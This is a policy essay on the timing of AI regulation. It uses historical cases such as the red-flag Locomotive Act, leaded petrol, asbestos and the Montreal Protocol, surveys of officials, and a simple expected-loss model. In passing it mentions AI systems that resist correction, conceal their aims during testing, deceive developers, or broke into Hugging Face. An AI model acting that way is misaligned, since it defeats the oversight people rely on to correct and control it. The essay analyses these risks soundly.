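Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the usual example of regulating a technology too early. It limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the Act to warn against rushing to regulate AI. The article argues that the Act denied people faster travel and kept other road users from learning how fast such vehicles could go, so more people were hurt after its repeal in 1896.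 It gives no data for the claim about injuries.

Parliament dropped the red flag requirement in 1878, as Motor Sport points out, but someone still had to walk ahead and the speed limits remained. Parliament had written the Act for steam engines of up to 14 tons that frightened horses and damaged roads, 20 years before cars existed. But the Act covered every self-propelled vehicle, and in 1881 a court applied it to a steam tricycle. Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, about a decade after the first practical cars. Its main mistakes were defining the vehicles too broadly and taking so long to correct this.

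Historians disagree about how much harm the law did. Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, concludes that it markedly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain and let entrepreneurs elsewhere take the lead. He bases this on a comparison of countries and does not measure the size of the effect. His figures also suggest a fast recovery, although they count makers without regard to size. Between 1895 and 1904, 334 British makers entered car production, against 322 in France and 94 in Germany, where inventors had built the first cars. Other historians blame Britain's slow start on cheap coal, efficient steam engines and large engineering firms' lack of interest.

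A law can be blamed for a delay it only partly caused, as happened with electric light in Britain. Parliament passed a Lighting Act in 1882, investment dried up, and large-scale electrification began only after Parliament amended the Act in 1888. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) reconstructs how much money electrical companies raised in this period and what their investors earned. In 1882, 39 British ventures raised £2.2 million, far more than ventures in any other country. Then the most successful company paid out its cash to its shareholders and directors and revealed undisclosed debts, and its share price collapsed. Kennedy and Delargy find that the Act did inhibit investment, with important exceptions, but they mainly blame that company for Britain's lag.

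The damage from American controls on encryption took much longer to appear. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally had to weaken the products they sold abroad. A typical export version used a 40-bit key, a secret number with about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student used a network of workstations to find such a key by trial and error in under four hours. The government also proposed back doors into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Court rulings and executive decisions had undone most of the controls by 2000.

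The weakened encryption stayed in use long afterwards. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) showed that an attacker could trick a modern browser and a website into using the old export version. An internet scan found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. This figure measures exposure, and nobody knows how much attackers stole. Any benefit is just as hard to measure, because intelligence agencies do not publish what weak encryption let them read. But the episode does show that a restriction can become entrenched, much as a technology can. Although the government could change its rules quickly, engineers were still removing the effects 15 years later.

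The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since May 2018, offers better evidence than either of these cases. Organisations must have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data, and must state the purpose in advance. Most studies of the law's effects compare the change in an outcome, such as investment, for a group under the law with the change for a similar group outside it. If investment in Europe fell by 5% while investment in America grew by 10%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 percentage points. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

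Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, analysed nearly 100,000 deals in the EU and the United States. They estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reduced American venture investment in the EU by 13%, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2025). Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, by about a third.

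Effects on innovation across the whole economy look smaller. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) describes research on German firms up to 2020 that found no fall in total innovation. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Martin and von Grafenstein had expected modest effects at most, but after reading the evidence they concluded that the GDPR was doing significant harm to innovation, even though several well-known papers had serious flaws. Survey results vary widely. In 2024, 52% of firms surveyed by a German digital-industry association said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, compared with 24% of information-economy firms in a research institute's survey.

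Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, explains why it is hard to measure the GDPR's cost by comparing firms in Europe with firms elsewhere. Many firms outside Europe adopted the same privacy practices for all their customers. If this slowed them down too, the comparison understates the law's cost. An unrelated economic shock that hit only Europe after the law took effect in May 2018 would make the comparison overstate it. Johnson also finds that the law hurt small firms most and reduced the data companies collect about people. These studies are good evidence that the GDPR was expensive, but they cannot show that it was a mistake, because nobody has convincingly estimated the value of the privacy it protects.

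These restrictions are better evidence against broad or unenforceable rules than against early ones. The Locomotive Act covered a machine its drafters had not imagined, the encryption controls were meant to contain mathematics that foreigners could also learn, and the GDPR extended a directive from 1995.

### Delays that cost too much

Delay has costs that are easier to count, because many of them are deaths and injuries.

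| Case | Early warning | First general controls | Ban or comprehensive law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1924 | 1973 | 1996 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 |
| Privately traded derivatives, United States | 1998 | None before the 2008 crash | 2010 |

In 1921 researchers at General Motors first added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. They knew of other additives but believed they could make more money with lead, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. In 1924 several workers who made the additive became delirious and died. Their deaths set off a public argument, which *The Ethyl Controversy* (Kovarik, 1993) follows through the newspapers. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year. A federal committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

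For decades afterwards, Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the industry, was the leading authority on lead in the environment. His findings determined an official threshold for safe exposure that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling use the term "Kehoe problem" for cases in which a few experts dominate a research field.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined records of lead in Americans' blood with figures for petrol use. They estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. The estimate relies on earlier research into how much lead lowers IQ, and it covers all exposure, some of which would have happened before any realistic ban. According to a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, eight centuries of Greek and Roman mining and smelting left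 at most 15% as much lead in Greenland's ice as petrol additives have left since the 1930s.

In Britain, the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. The government regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, but the rules did not cover builders and others who handled the finished product. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that asbestos workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer, but Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999. The cancer often appears decades after exposure, so a government that waited for deaths to peak would act long after most of the harmful exposure had happened.

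The agency's first volume of *Late lessons* (2001) cites a rare direct estimate of the harm caused by delay. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study calculated that a ban in 1965, when the link to the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases of death or illness. This projection leaves out some of the benefits of asbestos, which made buildings and ships safer from fire. Even if the estimate is off by a good deal, the difference would still be large.

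The effect of regulating financial derivatives late is harder to measure. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the American regulator of futures markets, asked whether privately traded derivatives needed new rules. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation. By 2008 the insurer AIG had promised, through derivatives, to cover far more losses on mortgage investments than it could pay, and the government committed about $182 billion to rescue it. Congress passed comprehensive rules for derivatives in 2010.

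Although the dates of the warning and the government's action are well established, the harm caused by the delay is uncertain. Official estimates put the output lost in the financial crisis at trillions of dollars, but nobody can say how much of that Born's rules would have prevented. In 2011, the majority of the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis concluded that derivatives had contributed significantly, while one dissenting member blamed government housing policy. The government also eventually recovered the money it had put into AIG.

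In all these cases, somebody gave a reasonable warning well before the government acted. The people who benefited from the technology were often a larger obstacle than officials' lack of knowledge, the cause of delay that Collingridge's dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are often delayed and spread across everyone. For example, a refinery owner knows exactly what a ban on lead will cost, but a parent cannot tell that a child has lost two or three IQ points.

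### Where control worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs had caused the hole.

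Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol before most of the potential harm from CFCs had happened, though companies had sold the chemicals for more than 50 years. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In that simulation, about two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065. Governments would probably have acted before then, so the simulation overstates what the treaty prevented. But the chemistry is well understood, so this estimate is firmer than those historians can usually give for disasters that did not happen.

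Several things helped the Montreal Protocol phase out CFCs. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes. The original treaty required only a 50% cut by the end of the century. Governments tightened it from 1990 onwards as the evidence and the substitutes improved, so they didn't have to agree on a complete ban at the start. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch.

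Regulators have also controlled dangers whose likelihood they could not calculate well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives civil aviation and nuclear power as examples. Engineers built in several layers of protection, a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems, and operators studied minor failures before they became major ones. The article attributes about 35 early deaths to the Chernobyl disaster, with some 4,000 more expected from cancer. It also estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in the United States alone in 2010. If strict nuclear rules led some countries to burn more coal, they may have caused deaths from pollution even while they prevented accidents.

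### What can such cases show?

Writers on technology policy choose examples that suit their argument. Opponents of early regulation cite the red flag law, while supporters cite lead and asbestos. In another example, The Regulatory Review says early railway officials worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. Collecting more examples this way won't show how often governments act too early or too late. To find that out, someone would have to list the warnings about every new technology, including forgotten false alarms, and check whether each proved right.

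A well-documented case can still show that something is possible. Leaded petrol shows that a government can receive a serious warning within three years of an invention and take about 50 more to act. Anyone who proposes waiting until AI's harms are clear therefore needs a reason to think officials will act then. The encryption controls show that a security restriction can make the country that imposes it less secure, and anyone proposing to restrict AI for security reasons should consider that risk.

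Averted disasters are a further problem because they leave little trace. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the work was necessary. The effect of caution is clearest when one country acts and another doesn't. An American drug reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, while doctors in West Germany and many other countries prescribed it. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. An AI disaster confined to one country might allow a similar comparison, but a global one would leave no unaffected country to compare.

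Society recovered in every case here, although many of the victims did not. People can only study disasters that someone survived, so these cases provide almost no evidence about the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. They do include smaller permanent losses. Canada closed its main cod fishery in 1992 after decades of overfishing, and more than 30 years later the stock was still far below its former size. According to research cited in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this happens to fisheries because political pressure leads officials to settle on an optimistic figure when nobody knows how much fishing is safe.

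The same article says that catching up late counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving". It mostly was with air pollution, since the air improved once cars and factories became cleaner. Whether harm from AI could be undone as readily is disputed, and past recoveries can't settle the question. The pace may also differ. Parliament took 31 years to free light vehicles from the Locomotive Act, while the AI Futures Project expects the most important changes in AI to happen within a few years.

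Regulators need evidence from people whom the industry does not control, whether or not mistakes about AI prove easy to correct. Researchers studying lead had the means to find the error in Kehoe's threshold much sooner, but for decades few of them worked independently of the companies. Much of the best evidence on AI-assisted research now comes from inside AI companies or reaches outsiders with large parts removed, so officials could repeat the mistake of relying on evidence the industry controls.

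*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have done best when a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory emits a known pollutant. They have struggled with new causes of harm and with technologies whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined. AI poses both familiar and unfamiliar dangers. A pathogen designed with AI would still spread like other pathogens, and a password stolen with AI would work like any other stolen password. Past experience of public health and computer security is therefore a fairly good guide to these risks, but nobody has comparable experience of a capable system that resists correction.

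The cases also support writing rules that officials can change quickly. The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts and a procedure for tightening them, while the Locomotive Act had no procedure for exempting vehicles that Parliament had not foreseen. A revisable rule helps whether a government has underestimated a danger or exaggerated it. But revising a rule cannot undo a permanent mistake, and some of the damage from the encryption controls outlasted their repeal.

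But governments shouldn't expect the Montreal Protocol's success to carry over to AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, just as only a few made most CFCs, but the CFC makers could sell a substitute that did the same job, while a company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to offer its customers. Cheating on CFCs is also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists sampling the air noticed an unexpected source of one banned gas and soon traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves much less for outsiders to measure, so governments would need access to data centres or to records of who owns the chips.

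## Why might officials misjudge advanced AI?

Officials may misjudge AI because they think someone else is dealing with it, according to MIRI, which also warns against treating AI as a normal technology. Its staff say that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem. MIRI thinks talk of winning an AI race relies on the policymakers' assumption, because building a system that nobody can control would not be a win for anyone.

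MIRI's main example from the industry is a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He said that if the chance of AI destroying civilisation were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent the disaster, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect". In the interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman put the chance at about 10% and asked for Pichai's estimate, but Pichai gave no number.

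"Rally" is MIRI's word, though Pichai did express faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment". He said people had to work very hard to make the technology turn out well, but he did not mention regulation. The interview is therefore a poor example of an engineer waiting for regulators, and a better one of someone trusting that people will notice a danger in time. The transcript is also inconsistent about how large he thinks the risk is. He calls it "pretty high" in the full interview, but seems to deny thinking so in the opening highlights, which repeat the same passage.

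MIRI's evidence about politicians comes partly from one unnamed policy adviser, whose impression as of June 2025 was that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe AI companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, gives similar testimony from Britain in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She recalls a parliamentarian who said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". The White House accord depends on a similar hope that companies will act on such risks themselves.

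MIRI and ControlAI both campaign for strict controls and choose which conversations to report, so a public exchange is better evidence. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked for a common slowdown, and David Sacks told them they didn't need anyone's permission. Each side had a reason for its position, so this was more than a misunderstanding, but each expected the other to move first, which usually leads to neglect.

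### What officials say when researchers ask

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, which 111 American national security practitioners completed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the government, and the median respondent had done so for ten years. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%.

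Most respondents did not expect AI to cause mass deaths. About a quarter put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many evidently think AI could escape human control without killing millions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. However, that figure covers only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave usable answers to both questions. It also includes the 16% of those 56 who chose the same range for both, and whose estimates may have been slightly above or below their limit. About 25 respondents clearly thought the risk was too high.

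The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, supported the work. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey is good evidence that some experienced officials take loss of control seriously, but not of how many do.

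Respondents also disagreed about whether their colleagues expect too much or too little of AI. One said the security establishment was still "fighting the war of 2023". Another believed that leaders overestimated what AI could do soon and underestimated how hard it is to fit into military equipment. Both could be right, because an official can overestimate this year's product while underestimating what the next few years of research will produce.

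Shorter surveys of Washington appear in Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) and HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*.

| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penta, 2026 | Federal policymakers and senior staff | Which areas most need more federal regulation? | AI came first by a wide margin |
| Punchbowl News, April 2026 | Capitol Hill staff | Is a federal AI framework likely to pass in this Congress? | 11% said it was (5% of Democrats, 18% of Republicans) |
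| HillFaith, on a survey by CNCT | Congressional aides | Who should regulate AI? | 57% wanted both federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties |

About two years before its 2026 survey, Punchbowl News found that 13% of respondents expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year. The questions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But people in Washington seem to have wanted AI rules for some time without expecting Congress to write them.

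### Information and expertise

Officials learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on the hacking abilities of their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). It was one of the first such briefings. It makes sense to ask the companies, since they know their models best, but a government also needs a way to check their answers.

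The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced AI. But Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, notes that its experts may lack the security agencies' classified information and hacking expertise. Several practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complained that the government could not verify what suppliers told it. One feared that companies would use this gap to shape policy for profit.

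This dependence can lead officials to underestimate or overestimate the danger. A company may play down a danger to avoid rules or exaggerate its model's power to impress investors. Companies have also warned of real dangers, as Anthropic did over Mythos. More reliably, officials hear about the dangers companies choose to test for and disclose, and may miss the rest.

Some policymakers also consult the companies' products. In a Penta survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). This gives companies another possible channel of influence, though it does not show that chatbots have changed anyone's mind about AI policy.

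Legislators rarely have anyone on their staff who can check what they hear about AI. A British member of Parliament typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staff member told her it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She based the percentage on her impressions and not on a test.

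The shortage of expertise mostly encourages neglect, because people who have seen only clumsy chatbots will probably underestimate what frontier models can do. It can also lead to poorly targeted rules, because someone who doesn't know how a model works may not know which stage of its development to regulate. Governments can partly fix the shortage by hiring experts, as Britain did when it set up its AI Security Institute, but legislators still need someone to tell them which of the institute's findings matter for a vote.

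### Lobbying and its limits

Technology companies spend heavily to influence legislators. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. She also reports that Silicon Valley companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 elections, through groups that aimed to unseat politicians they saw as unfriendly to AI development. The lobbyist count overstates the effort on AI, since companies like Amazon also lobby on other issues, such as tax and employment law.

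Lobbying against the cancelled May 2026 order won a delay and probably some concessions, but it did not stop the policy. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump to object shortly before he was due to sign the order. But Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the voluntary testing scheme, and more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to go further and require approval of powerful models. Trump signed a milder order 12 days later.

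This is fairly good evidence that lobbying changes what officials do, mostly toward lighter rules, but weaker evidence that it changes what they believe. Kahn relays Politico's account that Sacks told Trump voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and that a later administration might make it compulsory. Someone could accept both points and still think the models were dangerous.

### The race with China

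Sinha quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Many in Congress talk about AI in similar terms. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a researcher used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. Members of both parties often brought up China. About 20 members seemed to take human-level AI seriously, and the search found no substantial quotations from 151 others.

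The review lists 21 members who take the technology seriously, seven of whom worry mainly or only about losing to China. One of the seven, Nancy Mace, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The scores are noisy, as the review states, but its author checked many of the quotations against their sources.

The review shows that the race framing is common, but it does not show that the framing is mistaken. A rival with much better AI might gain a military advantage. The framing misleads officials when it hides dangers that both countries share, such as loss of control, and so encourages governments to neglect them. It can also encourage poorly targeted restrictions, such as the June directive that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's models.

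Some security officials support agreements despite international competition. In a survey of practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54% thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely, but 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons and only 10% opposed it.

### The pacing problem

Scholars call the growing gap between fast technological change and slower legal change "the pacing problem." *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides this gap into three delays. Governments take time to see what is happening, then to respond, and then to get help to the people affected. By Liu's standard, the second delay ends only with a substantive step, such as a binding duty or a formal review, and not with a speech or a preliminary consultation. Liu writes about robots and does not measure how long the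 delays last, but the standard is useful for judging Congress.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a broad AI law. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the part of the draft about catastrophic risk, was still waiting for a hearing in another committee. It would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review.

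Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, complained that Congress was waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. This delay is well documented, but how much it matters depends on how fast AI develops. If AI changes society over decades, a year in committee would do little harm and may improve the law. But several generations of models could appear in that year if the AI Futures Project is right about the speed of progress. Delay also lets a technology become entrenched, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts.

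Slow lawmaking can lead officials to misjudge AI, because those who know that a bill will take years may base it on the models they can see when they start, as the European Commission did when it first proposed the AI Act.

### False alarms and misleading words

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Companies kept training them, and no catastrophe followed. By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated the public debate about AI at least once a year since then.

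An official who remembers these episodes may discount the next warning. That is reasonable when someone predicted a specific harm by a specific date and it didn't happen, but less reasonable when the warning was about a small chance. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% over a decade, spread evenly, there is about a 97% chance that the first three years pass without one, so three quiet years are only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. False alarms probably make officials more likely to neglect the risk, though it is hard to show how much they have affected any particular decision.

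Sinha also blames the words people use to describe AI. A company that says its model "hallucinates" implies that the model normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse, but the model produces true and false sentences in the same way. He thinks phrases like "rogue agency" also mislead by suggesting that software has a mind.

Besides misdirecting fear, such language can lead officials to dismiss a real problem. García Martínez found that some people thought an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive its developers. Someone who believes this, and doubts that software can be conscious, will see no reason to test for deception. Plain language can also mislead. Sinha calls a language model a "text-prediction engine", which describes how it works but not what it can do. A chess program only calculates, but it beats every human player. Both kinds of language could plausibly mislead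 officials, but the evidence comes from examples, not from experiments with officials.

### Pressures toward overreaction

A dramatic event can make officials act on whatever is in the news. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the attack and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban work on superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. Asking questions is hardly an overreaction, but a ban might be one, depending on which view of AI is right.

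How officials treated two models in spring 2026 is a clearer sign that publicity matters. According to Kahn, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos. Officials may have had other reasons, including their quarrel with Anthropic. But Mythos was the model that had alarmed the banks, and the two models differed less in ability than in how officials treated them.

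Public anger adds to the pressure on officials to regulate AI. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a representative sample of 1,330 American adults, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one. The survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos and months before the Hugging Face break-in, so those events did not create the demand for regulation. Many people are angry about jobs, children's mental health or data centres near their homes, and politicians could respond with a restriction that addresses none of these problems.

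Kapoor and Narayanan add that restricting a few companies is easier than paying for resilience. The export directive and the unfunded defensive measures of June 2026 fit their argument. But the companies are rich and well connected, and the May cancellation shows that a president may struggle to impose even a voluntary scheme on them.

### Would better information change policy?

Officials do not always say what they believe. British parliamentarians and their staff who saw ControlAI's campaign statement predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. García Martínez, who had given 140 introductory briefings by then, says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get and that support spread more easily after 40 or 50. Fortune (2026) reported that by July more than 125 lawmakers were backing a campaign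 for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

Some of the later signatories may have been worried all along and waited until it was safe to say so. Others may have followed colleagues without much thought, since signing doesn't commit them to spending money or voting for a law. Concern about AI is also less taboo in Britain than the early predictions implied. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has publicly warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library.

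American legislators express very different concerns in the same meeting. At a House roundtable in April 2026, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. Eric Burlison, a Republican, compared one company's factories to Star Trek and later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A legislator can fear a technology and still want the jobs it brings. A reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* who works in politics warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill to address it. Votes would be better evidence than speeches, but Congress has held few on AI safety.

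Officials who doubt their department's policy have good reason to say so only anonymously, so answers given in confidence may be franker than public statements. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that only 29% leaned towards speed over safety, while 32% leaned towards safety and 38% wanted a balance. The survey did not target the people who wrote the strategy, so the difference may instead reflect disagreement between the two groups.

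Better information would correct some mistakes. An official could learn that company boards do not always stop dangerous projects, or that two models deserve similar treatment. About a third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians García Martínez briefed went on to support ControlAI's campaign, although people who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who refuse.

However, informed officials may still disagree about what to do, or not know how to act. Some members of Congress who take human-level AI seriously think America should slow down and cooperate, while others think it must build the technology first. One British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Someone in that position needs a workable bill, or an agency with the staff to enforce one, more than another warning. Even Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in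 AI and chairs the House task force on the subject, was still waiting for a vote on his bills in September.

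## How can a government decide when it does not know which view is right?

An official who does not fully believe either camp still has to choose a policy. Economists usually approach such choices by comparing expected losses. For each policy, they multiply the loss in each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome, then add up the results. This method can show how likely it would have to be that advanced AI is dangerous for strict measures to have a lower expected loss than lenient ones, but it cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

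### A small model

Suppose AI is either catastrophically dangerous, with probability p, or normal. If it is dangerous and the government has only ordinary rules, society suffers a loss L. Strict measures, such as a halt, cost C in either case and prevent a share e of the loss. The expected loss is pL under ordinary rules and C + p(1 − e)L under strict measures, so strict measures are better when

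p > C / (eL)

All the numbers in this model are only illustrative. If C = 2, L = 100 and e = 0.5, the threshold is 2/50, or 4%. If strict measures prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would be 20%. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should therefore support strict measures in the first case and oppose them in the second.

Much of the dispute about restricting AI is about e. Kapoor and Narayanan expect dangerous capabilities to spread within months whatever governments do, so they would put e close to zero, where hardly any value of p would justify restrictions. Supporters of a treaty would put e higher because they think a halt that covers every country could prevent most of the loss.

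Strict measures may also do some harm, h, if AI turns out to be normal, for example by leaving the market to a few firms. They are then better only if the expected loss they prevent, peL, exceeds C + (1 − p)h, so the threshold for p becomes (C + h)/(eL + h). With h = 3, the threshold rises from 4% to about 9.4% if e = 0.5, and from 20% to about 38% if e = 0.1.

### The value of waiting for a warning

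A government can also spend a small amount now to prepare, and adopt strict measures only if it detects the danger. Let k be the cost of preparing, and d the probability that, if AI is dangerous, officials find out in time for strict measures to work as well as they would have from the start. Assume for now that there are no false alarms. After a timely warning, the government spends C and avoids a loss of eL, so the expected loss is k + pL − pd(eL − C).

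With k = 0.2, p = 5%, e = 0.5 and h = 0, the expected losses are 5 for ordinary rules, 4.5 for strict measures and 5.2 − 2.4d for preparing. Preparing beats ordinary rules if d is above about 0.08, but it beats strict measures only if d is above about 0.29. The next table shows how the comparison changes with p when officials have an even chance of getting a timely warning.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Ordinary rules | Strict measures | Preparing (d = 0.5) |
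|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 12.0 | 15.4 |

At 20%, preparing beats strict measures only if d is above about 0.85. People who think catastrophe is likely therefore have good reason to be impatient with proposals to wait and see, even if they trust the warning system fairly well.

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information. At p = 5%, a perfect warning system would reduce the expected loss to 2.6 before counting its own cost, 1.9 less than under strict measures. The whole saving comes from not spending C in the 95% of cases in which AI is normal. With these numbers, a government should pay up to 1.9 for a perfect warning and much less for an unreliable one.

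Narayanan and Kapoor would put d fairly high because they expect small failures to come first, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put it close to zero because they expect a misaligned system to hide its aims. The AI Futures Project worries more about speed. Officials might see the danger clearly but still need two years to pass a law, and a warning that arrives too late to act on does not count towards d.

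The value of d probably also differs between dangers. Tests reveal a model's skill at hacking, as they did with Mythos, when defenders had time to prepare, but they do not reveal an aim that the model conceals during testing. A government could therefore reasonably wait for evidence about the first danger and take precautions against the second, a distinction that a single number for "AI risk" would hide.

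The model makes preparation look better in two ways. It assumes that measures adopted in a hurry work as well as those adopted calmly, which may not be true, and it ignores false alarms. If late measures prevented 30% of the loss instead of 50%, d would have to exceed 0.5 for preparing to beat strict measures at p = 5%. False alarms matter less with these numbers. If officials wrongly imposed strict measures in a tenth of the cases where AI was normal, the required d would rise from 0.29 to about 0.37. But if strict measures also do harm, waiting to impose them looks better again. With h = 3, strict measures at p = 5% are worse than ordinary rules, so preparing only has to beat ordinary rules.

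### Can anyone say how likely the danger is?

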